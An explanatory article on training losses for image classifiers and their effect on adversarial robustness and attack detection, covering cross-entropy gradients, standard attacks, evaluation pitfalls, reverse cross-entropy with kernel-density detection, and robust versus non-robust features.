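# Training losses that remove useless features from classifiers, and their effect on adversarial robustness and attack detection

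## Classifiers, adversarial attacks and detectors: the terms needed

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or bird. Nearly all classifiers in current use are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the computer runs labelled pictures through the network, measures the error of each output with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The choice of loss therefore affects which features the network learns. A feature is any function of the input that the network computes and that influences its outputs.

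In 2013, papers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues and by Battista Biggio and colleagues described inputs that an attacker had altered slightly so that a trained classifier got them wrong. Most defences since then have added something to the classifier or to its training data. A smaller group of researchers has instead changed the loss, hoping to stop the network from learning features that mainly help an attacker. In *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model*, Chyou, Su and Hsu (2023) use the term "useless features" for those that influence an output without being needed for correct classification, and propose a loss that holds the wrong-class outputs constant. Related work separates features that predict the label reliably from features that also predict it but can be reversed by a small change to the image.

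### From pixels to probabilities

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit or raw output. A picture's true output is the logit of the class it belongs to, and its false outputs are the logits of all the other classes.

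The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. Training needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit does not change these probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 10 keeps the ranking but makes the probabilities far more extreme.

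The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

The gradient of this loss, its rate of change with respect to each logit, is short enough to derive in a line. The first term contributes −1 for the true output and nothing for the others; the second contributes $p_k$ for every class. Writing $y_k$ for the label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest),

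$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k.$$

That is probability minus label, a result found in textbooks such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

### The constant push on the false outputs

Take a classifier with three classes and a picture of a cat, and suppose that the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the gradient is −0.335 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for bird. Training moves against the gradient: the cat logit goes up and both others go down. If a step could change the logits directly by the full gradient, they would become 2.335, 0.755 and −0.090, and the probability of cat would rise to 0.772. (In reality the step changes the weights, which all pictures share, so the logits follow only roughly.)

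If training continues until the logits are 6, −1 and −2, the network gives cat a probability of 99.9%. The classification is already correct, but the gradient is still about 0.0009 for dog and 0.0003 for bird, so the next step lowers both logits again. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) points out that no finite set of logits reaches the minimum of this loss. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) says that cross-entropy pushes the margins between the true output and the false ones to grow without limit, but that the push gets weaker.

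Training never stops pushing the wrong classes' logits down because the label sets their targets to exactly 0. Label smoothing, which the Inception paper introduced, replaces the 1 with a target slightly below 1 and the 0s with targets slightly above 0. In the three-class case with a smoothing of 0.1, dog and bird each get a target of about 0.033. Once the probability of dog falls below that, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the dog logit back up.

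Chyou and colleagues attribute features for "why they are not something" to the downward push on the false outputs, and they think people do not use such features to recognise objects. The gradient formula alone does not establish that the push produces these features. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so a network could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by raising the true output and leaving the false outputs unchanged. Ordinary training pushes the false outputs down but does not require them to move. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks learn extra features in response and whether an attacker benefits from them.

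### Adversarial examples and the usual attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an input $x$ to class $c$, an adversarial example is a valid input $z$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ for which a class other than $c$ has the highest logit. The distance $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. Most papers measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale (often written 8/255) lets a pixel with value 120 take any value from 112 to 128.

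Changes this small can alter a classifier's output because they add up across many pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same effect to occur.

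A handful of attacks recur in nearly every experiment on the subject:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats smaller steps of the same kind.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, is nearly the same as BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, searches for a perturbation as small as possible that still changes the answer.
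- The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for the least distortion, by optimising an objective built from the logits.
- AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds.

Most of the experiments use two small datasets. MNIST contains 28 × 28 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. Almost all its pixels are either ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, so a classifier can tolerate large changes to each one. Researchers commonly let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range on MNIST, and by up to about 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

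### Adversarial training

The best-tested defence is to train the network on adversarial examples generated during training. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical in 2014 by giving equal weight to the loss on clean MNIST images and the loss on their FGSM versions. The network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This was a modest test because the network had been trained against the same attack.

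Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated the method as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, for which they used PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs that the attack finds. Their best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate. Three years later, Croce and Hein attacked the CIFAR-10 defence again and measured 44% accuracy, a small drop by the standards of the field.

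The method is slow because every training step has to construct new attacks first. *Fast is better than free* (Wong and Rice, 2020) reduced the computing time considerably by returning to single-step attacks with a random start. The method also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for a budget of 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy is 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Changing the loss is appealing largely because it might avoid both the extra computation and the drop in clean accuracy.

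### Two aims, and how to score them

A training loss can help defend a network in two ways. It can help the network classify attacked inputs correctly, as adversarial training does, or it can make attacked inputs look different from clean ones, so that a detector can flag them and the system can refuse to answer. A network may do badly at the first and well at the second. For example, if it classifies every attacked picture of a cat as "dog" but with unusually low logits, a detector can use the low logits to catch the attacks even though the labels are wrong.

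Two scores measure the first aim. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Robust accuracy is an upper estimate, since a better attack may lower it. When a paper uses several attacks, it should count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

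A detector computes a suspicion score for each input and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a false positive rate of 1%.

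A low false positive rate is especially important when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 pictures, 10 of which are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector would flag nine or ten of the attacks, along with about 500 harmless pictures.

System clean accuracy takes these refusals into account. It is the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts and the network classifies correctly. If a network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and its detector flags 5% of them, system clean accuracy is between 90% and 95%, depending on how many of the flagged images the network had classified correctly. Some papers, including Chyou and colleagues', measure the false positive rate only on images that the network classified correctly. In that case, readers have to calculate system clean accuracy themselves by multiplying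 clean accuracy by one minus the false positive rate.

### How a weak test flatters a defence

All these scores depend on whether the attack takes the defence into account. An oblivious attack targets the classifier as if it were undefended. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence, including any detector. The difference is especially large for detectors. An oblivious attacker tries only to cause a wrong answer, regardless of what else happens to the logits, so the attack may leave traces that are easy to spot. An adaptive attacker also tries to avoid leaving those traces, so a high true positive rate against oblivious attacks is little evidence of a high rate against adaptive ones.

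*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) provides the guidelines that the field still cites on this point. It adopts the principle from cryptography that a defender may keep a replaceable key secret but should assume that the attacker knows how the system works. It calls withstanding an oblivious, or "zero-knowledge", attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". Running existing attacks with default settings is also insufficient, because the designers of those attacks tuned them against earlier defences.

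A defence can also defeat standard attacks by accident. FGSM, PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of a loss, so they fail if the defence makes that gradient vanish or point in a useless direction, even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. This effect is called gradient masking. Multiplying the three-class classifier's logits by 1,000, to get 2,000, 1,000 and 0, is enough to cause it. Every decision stays the same, but the computer now rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1 and those of dog and bird to 0. Probability minus label is then zero for every class, so the cross-entropy gradient that an attack would follow is also zero.

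Croce and Hein found the effect in a CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues. Their PGD variant that uses the cross-entropy loss lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.67%, which made it look almost perfectly robust. The full AutoAttack ensemble lowered it to 40.22%, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. Any loss that reshapes the logits can cause the same overestimate of robustness, because the standard attacks compute their gradients from the logits.

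Carlini and colleagues list checks that reveal masking. Iterative attacks should beat single-step ones. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and with no limit on the size of the perturbation the attack should succeed every time. White-box attacks, which have full access to the network, should beat black-box attacks, which lack that access. A model by Xiao and colleagues, also in Croce and Hein's collection, fails the last check: one white-box attack left its accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while random search without gradients cut it to 20.44%. Carlini and colleagues also warn against relying on FGSM alone, testing only with the attack used in training, and counting near-duplicates such as BIM and PGD as separate evidence. They ask for a ROC curve for defences that reject inputs, and add that a useless defence could pass the whole list.

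The choice of test can change measured robust accuracy substantially. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, robust accuracy was lower than published in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. Some of those papers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. AutoAttack has since become routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports it alongside FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner at a budget of 8/255. But Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and its four attacks aim only to make the classifier give a wrong answer, so the standard form is an oblivious attack when the classifier has a detector attached.

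## 2017–2018: reverse cross-entropy, a training loss built to help a detector

By 2017 a number of researchers had stopped trying to classify attacked images correctly and were trying to detect them. They usually added a detector to a network already trained with cross-entropy. Some trained a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones, some gave the classifier an extra class for attacks, and some computed statistics from the hidden layers. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published tests in which attackers who knew how these detectors worked got past them, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019).

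These detectors relied on whatever features ordinary training produced. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Pang, Du and colleagues proposed a new training loss, reverse cross-entropy, and kept an existing detector. In their 2018 conference slides for the paper, they describe the aim as training models to work better with existing detectors.

### The kernel density detector

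The detector they kept came from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). It is based on the assumption that realistic pictures occupy only a thin region (a "manifold") of the space of all possible pixel grids, and that an attack pushes a picture off it. Feinman and colleagues looked for this displacement in the last hidden layer because deeper layers tend to arrange each class in a simpler shape than the raw pixels do.

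Write $h(x)$ for the list of numbers that the last hidden layer produces for an image $x$, and $X_{\hat y}$ for the training images of the class $\hat y$ that the network predicts. The kernel density of $x$, in the averaged form that Pang and colleagues use, is

$$KD(x) = \frac{1}{|X_{\hat y}|} \sum_{x_i \in X_{\hat y}} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x_i) - h(x)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each training image of the predicted class contributes a number between 0 and 1, depending on how close it lies to $x$. At distance $\sigma$ the contribution is 0.37, and at three times that distance it is about 0.0001. The density is high when many training images lie nearby and low when $x$ is isolated, and the detector flags an image if its density falls below a threshold. If the bandwidth $\sigma$ is too small, the estimate has gaps between neighbouring training images, and if it is too large, the estimate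 smooths out the differences in density. Feinman and colleagues chose the value that made the training data most likely.

To check the idea, they followed several MNIST digits through the steps of a BIM attack. Each image's density with respect to its original class fell while its density with respect to the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed, so an attack that stops early tends to leave the image in a low-density region, far from real members of the wrong class.

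The density is less useful when an attacked image lands close to real images of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a second measure for those cases. They ran the network 50 times with hidden units switched off at random and recorded how much the outputs varied. They then combined the two measures with a small logistic regression, trained on examples of all the attacks in the test. Its AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results ranged from 0.72 for FGSM to 0.95 for a version of BIM that continues well past the decision boundary. All of these attacks were oblivious. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the density measure by adding a penalty for low density to their attack. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner also found that density alone worked poorly on CIFAR-10.

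### Entropy among the wrong classes

Pang and colleagues began with the simplest possible suspicion score, the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its predicted class. Confidence fails as a test because many attacks produce wrong answers with very high confidence. They looked instead at how the network divides the remaining probability among the classes it did not choose. Their measure, non-ME, is the entropy of the non-maximal elements of the output. With $K$ classes and predicted class $\hat y$,

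$$\text{non-ME}(x) = -\sum_{i \neq \hat y} q_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \neq \hat y} p_j}.$$

Dividing by the sum makes the $q_i$ add up to 1. In the earlier three-class example, with logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for bird, the leftover probabilities are 0.245 and 0.090. Rescaling gives 0.731 and 0.269, which have an entropy of 0.582. If dog and bird had equal probabilities, the entropy would be log 2, or 0.693.

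Non-ME is at most $\log(K-1)$, and it reaches this value exactly when all the $q_i$ are equal. This is because the logarithm curves downwards, so the average of $\log(1/q_i)$, weighted by $q_i$, cannot exceed the logarithm of the weighted average of $1/q_i$. That weighted average is $K-1$, the number of terms. For ten classes, the maximum is $\log 9$, about 2.20.

Lemma 1 of the paper states this geometrically. The $q_i$ are a softmax over the logits of the classes other than the predicted class $\hat y$, so they depend only on the differences between those logits. Moving an image's hidden-layer representation without changing these differences leaves non-ME unchanged, even if the logit of $\hat y$ changes. Within the region where the network predicts $\hat y$, non-ME is highest exactly where all the other logits are equal.

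Theorem 1 considers an attacker who has to preserve the differences between the wrong-class logits. Suppose a clean cat image has logits of 6 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for bird. The label changes when the cat and dog logits become equal, with the bird logit still one lower. The network's confidence there is $1/(2 + e^{-1})$, or 0.42. If the clean logits were 6, −1 and −1 instead, all three classes would tie at the crossing point and the confidence would be one third. The theorem proves that, with $K$ classes, the highest confidence the attacker can get at the crossing point is smallest when the clean image's wrong-class logits are equal, and that it is then $1/K$. With ten classes this is 0.1, whereas an attacker who can make two classes tie and leave the other eight far behind gets nearly 0.5.

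In practice the detector would accept any input whose non-ME is above a threshold, so an attack could succeed without maximizing non-ME. Pang and colleagues argue with a three-class drawing that the nearest undetected adversarial example is still farther away, almost everywhere, than the nearest adversarial example of any kind. For example, the straight-line distance from the logits (6, −1, −1) to the nearest tie between cat and dog is 4.95, and the distance to the three-way tie is 5.72, or 15% more. With ten classes the corresponding increase is 34%. How these distances translate into pixel changes depends on the network, and neither the theorem nor the arithmetic sets a minimum change in pixels.

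An attacker can also get around the theorem, because it covers only the point where the image crosses the boundary. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat so that its logits are −1, 6 and −1, the classifier confidently answers "dog" and the non-ME is as high as possible. Equal wrong-class outputs make it harder for an attacked image to go undetected just past the boundary, but they don't help detect one that has moved into the region where real dogs lie.

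### Turning the labels upside down

The theory calls for a network that gives every clean image equal wrong-class probabilities. Label smoothing is an obvious candidate because its targets for the wrong classes are already equal. Pang and colleagues write it with a "reverse label vector" $R$, which has a 0 for the correct class $y$ and $1/(K-1)$ for each of the others:

$$\ell_\lambda = -\log p_y - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \log p_k.$$

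Minimising this loss trains the network towards a probability of $1/(1+\lambda)$ for the correct class and $\lambda/\big((1+\lambda)(K-1)\big)$ for each wrong one. With ten classes and $\lambda = 1/9$, the targets are 0.9 and 0.011. Pang and colleagues call label smoothing biased because even a perfectly trained network would output 0.9 for a class whose true label is 1. The bias distorts the probabilities but does not change the predicted class as long as $\lambda < K-1$, because the correct class then keeps the highest target.

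Their own loss drops the first term and keeps the second:

$$\ell_R = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \log p_k = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y} \log p_k.$$

This loss trains the network to rank the correct class last. It is lowest when the correct class has probability 0 and the other classes share the total equally. After training, Pang and colleagues flip the sign of every logit before the softmax, so the correct class moves from last to first. For example, if an image of a cat gets logits of −4 for cat and 1 for each of two other classes, the flip changes them to 4, −1 and −1, and the softmax gives probabilities of 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007.

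The difference from ordinary training shows in the gradient, which is again probability minus label, but with $R$ as the label. If the reverse logits for the cat are −4 (cat), 1.5 (dog) and 0.5 (bird), the gradient is 0.23 for dog and −0.23 for bird, which pushes the two strongly towards equality. A cross-entropy network with the equivalent outputs of 4, −1.5 and −0.5 already gives cat a probability of 98.5%, and its gradients for dog and bird are only 0.004 and 0.011. Reverse cross-entropy therefore keeps correcting the network for as long as one wrong class scores above another, whereas cross-entropy nearly stops once the answer is right.

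Reverse cross-entropy can penalise useless features, although Pang and colleagues do not use that term. If a feature raises the dog output relative to the bird output on pictures of cats, it increases the loss even when the network classifies every cat correctly. A feature that moves both outputs by the same amount is not penalised, provided that the gap to the cat output remains wide, because the loss equalises the wrong-class outputs without fixing their level. The loss that Chyou and colleagues proposed in 2023 instead holds those outputs constant.

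### How close to the true label

The sign flip might be expected to spoil the probabilities. Theorem 2 limits the damage. If every probability of the reverse classifier comes within $\alpha$ of its target in $R$, and $\alpha$ is much smaller than $1/K$, then after the flip

- every probability lies within $\alpha(K-1)^2$ of the ordinary label;
- any two wrong-class probabilities lie within $2\alpha^2(K-1)^2$ of each other.

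For ten classes and a training error of 0.001, the first bound is 0.001 × 81 = 0.081 and the second is 2 × 0.000001 × 81 = 0.000162.

The proof uses the fact that negating a logit turns its exponential into its reciprocal. A reverse probability of 0.001 for the correct class becomes a weight of 1,000. The nine wrong classes, with reverse probabilities of about 0.111, get weights of about 9 each, or 81 together. The correct class therefore gets 1,000/1,081, or 92.5%, of the probability, which is 0.075 short of 1 and within the bound. As $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the output approaches the true label exactly, which is why Pang and colleagues call their procedure unbiased, unlike label smoothing.

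The second bound is more useful for detection. Each wrong class receives about 0.0083, so a gap of 0.000162 is only 2% of that, and non-ME stays very close to its maximum. A cross-entropy network with the same training error of 0.001 could assign the whole 0.001 to a single wrong class and nothing to the other eight, which would make its non-ME zero even though its answer was nearly perfect.

However, both bounds grow with the square of the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, as in the ImageNet photograph collection, a reverse probability of 0.0001 for the correct class becomes an ordinary probability of about 1% after the flip. The predicted class is still correct, since each of the others gets about 0.1%, but the output is far from the true label. The training error would have to be far smaller for the theorem to guarantee an output close to that label. Pang and colleagues left ImageNet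 to future work and expected it to need more tuning.

### Accuracy and detection when the attacker ignores the detector

Pang and colleagues trained two standard networks, ResNet-32 and ResNet-56, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network once with cross-entropy and once with reverse cross-entropy, using the same learning rates and number of steps. With the detector switched off, ResNet-32's error on CIFAR-10 was 7.02% with reverse cross-entropy and 7.13% with cross-entropy. ResNet-56 had a lower error with cross-entropy, 6.49% compared with 6.60%.

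In the reviews on NIPS's page for *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018), one anonymous reviewer asked whether such small differences were statistically significant. On CIFAR-10 they almost certainly are not, because each gap is 11 images out of 10,000 and the sampling error of a single error rate near 7% is about 25 images. The sensible reading is that, when the detector refuses no images, the new loss does not measurably reduce clean accuracy on ten-class problems, which is a good result for a defence.

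The networks also classified more attacked images correctly under FGSM, BIM and two other gradient-based attacks. Pang and colleagues explain that their networks' gradients guide such attacks less accurately, which is close to describing gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack relies less on the quality of each gradient because it runs for thousands of steps, and it fooled the reverse cross-entropy network every time. Wiyatno and colleagues write in their survey that the loss makes a model more robust in general. The 100% success rate makes that claim hard to support against a persistent attacker, unless robustness means the size of the change needed to fool the model. By that measure, the gain on CIFAR-10 was modest. The average distortion under the Carlini-Wagner attack, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

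Detection improved much more. The table below gives the AUROC, multiplied by 100, for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. CE is cross-entropy and RCE is reverse cross-entropy.

| Oblivious attack | Density, CE | Density, RCE | Non-ME, CE | Non-ME, RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 98.0 | 66.9 | 91.4 |
| BIM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| BIM aimed at the least likely class | 84.2 | 93.9 | 37.1 | 77.8 |
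| JSMA (changes a few selected pixels) | 85.8 | 95.4 | 27.3 | 91.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.3 | 98.2 | 50.2 | 94.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 75.4 | 91.8 | 28.8 | 53.6 |
| Average | 90.1 | 96.2 | 45.8 | 80.0 |

With the density detector, the reverse loss does better than cross-entropy on four attacks, ties on BIM and does slightly worse on FGSM, scoring 98.0 against 99.7. The FGSM attack was crude, with an average distortion of almost 30, nearly four times what an attacker could produce by changing every pixel by the usual 8. The largest gain, from 75.4 to 91.8, came against the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, which produces wrong answers with a confidence above 99%. Network confidence fails as a detector for this attack. Its AUROC was 0.0 with cross-entropy and 0.2 with the reverse loss, meaning that practically every attacked image had a higher confidence than the clean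 ones.

Non-ME shows the clearest difference between the training methods. It averages 45.8, slightly worse than guessing, on networks trained with cross-entropy, and 80.0 on those trained with the new loss. On MNIST, the new loss raises it from 58.7 to 96.4. So the loss changes the network as the theory predicts. But the density detector, which the theory covers much less, beats non-ME on every CIFAR-10 attack. Under the high-confidence attack, non-ME falls to 53.6 even with the new loss, as one would expect if those images end up deep inside the wrong class's region.

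The density detector used a bandwidth $\sigma^2$ ten times smaller for the reverse loss than for cross-entropy, so the comparison is between different detector settings as well as different losses. That may well be fair, since the two losses spread images differently, but it makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the loss itself. One NIPS reviewer suspected that the detector would still flag many clean images, and pointed out that attackers might want the system to refuse inputs, because shutting down an automatic system can also be harmful. Another reviewer thought the paper could drop the oblivious tests, because other researchers had already solved that problem several times.

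Reverse cross-entropy also made it easier for the detector to distinguish attacked images from images to which Pang and colleagues had added harmless random noise. With cross-entropy, the noisy images had densities similar to those of some attacked images, so a detector would confuse the two. With reverse cross-entropy, the noisy images had densities close to those of clean images and different from those of attacked ones.

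### When the attacker knows about the detector

Pang and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, which many defence papers of the time did not. They used the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that its inventors had designed against kernel density. Besides fooling the classifier, this attack tries to bring the following penalty down to zero:

$$f_2(x^*) = \max\big(-\log KD(x^*) - \eta,\; 0\big).$$

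Here $x^*$ is the attacked image and $\eta$ is the median of $-\log KD$ over the training set. The penalty is zero when the attacked image has at least the density of the median training image, so the attacker aims for an image that the detector scores as at least as typical as half of the training data.

On CIFAR-10, every attacked image reached that target when the network had been trained with cross-entropy, with an average distortion of 1.26. With reverse cross-entropy, 12% of the images missed the target, and the average distortion rose to 3.89. The share that missed rose far more on MNIST, from 1% to 77%, and the average distortion rose from 17.12 to 31.59. Averaged over both datasets, the attack also took longer, about 22 minutes per image instead of 12 on a powerful graphics processor of the period.

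The MNIST figures are impressive, but on CIFAR-10 the detector misses most attacks by an informed attacker. The share of 0.12 means that 88% of the attacked images fooled the classifier and had a density at or above the training median. A detector with its threshold at the median would reject about half of all clean images and catch only 12% of these attacks, whereas rejecting half of all images at random would catch about half of them. Any lower threshold, such as one that rejects 5% of clean images, would catch at most the same 12%.

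The remaining result is the distortion, which roughly tripled. Pang and colleagues emphasise this, showing attacked images with visible noise and arguing that such images are not strictly adversarial examples. The reviewer who examined the adaptive attack most closely also found them distinguishable from clean images, and judged that the evaluation appeared sound. Yet a distortion of 3.89 is not large by the field's usual standard. The common budget allows an attacker to change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8, which produces a distortion of 8 on this measure. The two measures are not interchangeable, because the budget limits the change to each pixel, while an average of 3.89 can hide individual pixels that changed by much more than 8. Even so, the result shows that an attacker has to distort images more to avoid detection, but falls well short of showing that undetected attacks exceed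 the budget other defences have to withstand.

A weaker attacker, who knows the method but has no access to the network, was less successful. Pang and colleagues ran the same density-aware attack on a ResNet-32 and then passed the images to a ResNet-56. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15% of them fooled the second network. The density detector's AUROC on the transferred images was 0.750 when both networks used cross-entropy and 0.849 when both used the reverse loss. The reverse loss therefore improved detection against this weaker attacker, although much of the protection came from the low transfer rate.

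The density-aware attack had produced images with low confidence, so a system that checked both density and confidence could still have caught them. In a test reported in the appendix, Pang and colleagues therefore made the attack aim for higher confidence as well. None of the resulting images met the density criterion on either dataset, and they concluded that this attack has difficulty fooling both measures at once. This is not evidence for the new loss, because the attack failed just as completely on the cross-entropy networks. The search probably broke down, since images that satisfy both conditions exist. The classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a dog "dog" with high confidence, about half of such photographs have a density above the median, and with enough distortion an attacker could turn any cat image into one of them. A better-tuned attack on both measures might have succeeded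 against both kinds of network.

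## 2019–2020: which features are useless, and which are useful but easy to attack

Reverse cross-entropy made attacks easier to detect, but its tests did not show which features the network had stopped using. This matters for any loss that removes features, because removing a feature should lower clean accuracy only if the network needs it to recognise images. In 2019 and 2020, several researchers produced definitions and experiments that help to separate the features a network needs from those it does not, mostly while trying to explain why adversarial examples exist.

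### Definitions of usefulness

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They rescale every feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho.$$

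It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the attacker's permitted set $\Delta(x)$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and a measure of ear shape is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If an attacker can shift this measure by 0.1, its correlation with the label falls from 1 to 0.9, so it is robust. A measure of fine texture might average 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs. If the attacker can shift that by 0.5, its correlation falls from 0.3 to −0.2, and the texture indicates the wrong class. A feature that averages 0 for both classes is useless, but an attacker can still use it if the network gives it any weight.

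These definitions test each feature separately. Chyou and colleagues later call a feature useless if the classifier doesn't need it. A feature can therefore be useful under these definitions but useless under theirs, if it correlates with the label but adds nothing to what the other features already provide.

Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features. The network learns to use any feature that correlates with the label, because doing so lowers the loss.

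### Two kinds of altered training set

To test whether real images contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust ones from CIFAR-10. They assumed that an adversarially trained network used mainly robust features. For each training image, they started from a different image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for it as for the training image. They gave the new image the training image's label, so the features the network used still matched the label, while everything else came from an unrelated picture.

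They then trained a new network on these images with ordinary training, without attacks, and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they used the same procedure with an ordinary network to build another training set.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
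| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The budgets here limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, measured with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, so these attacks are milder than those with the usual budget of 8/255.

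Changing the training images was enough to make an ordinary network partly robust. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and also tried the Carlini-Wagner loss, and its accuracy under attack levelled off near 48% at the smaller perturbation budget. This supports the idea behind the losses in this field, that learning fewer features can make a network more robust. The procedure does not reduce the computation needed for a defence, because it first requires an adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy fell by almost ten points, but the control lost nearly eight, so most of the drop probably came from rebuilding the images.

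The opposite experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues gave every training image a new class, then perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. To a person, these images look normal but mislabelled, such as a cat labelled "dog". The researchers then trained a new network on them and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

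With the new classes chosen at random, the network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it reached 87.9%. The only systematic link between image and label was in the perturbations, so they must have contained features that help classify normal images.

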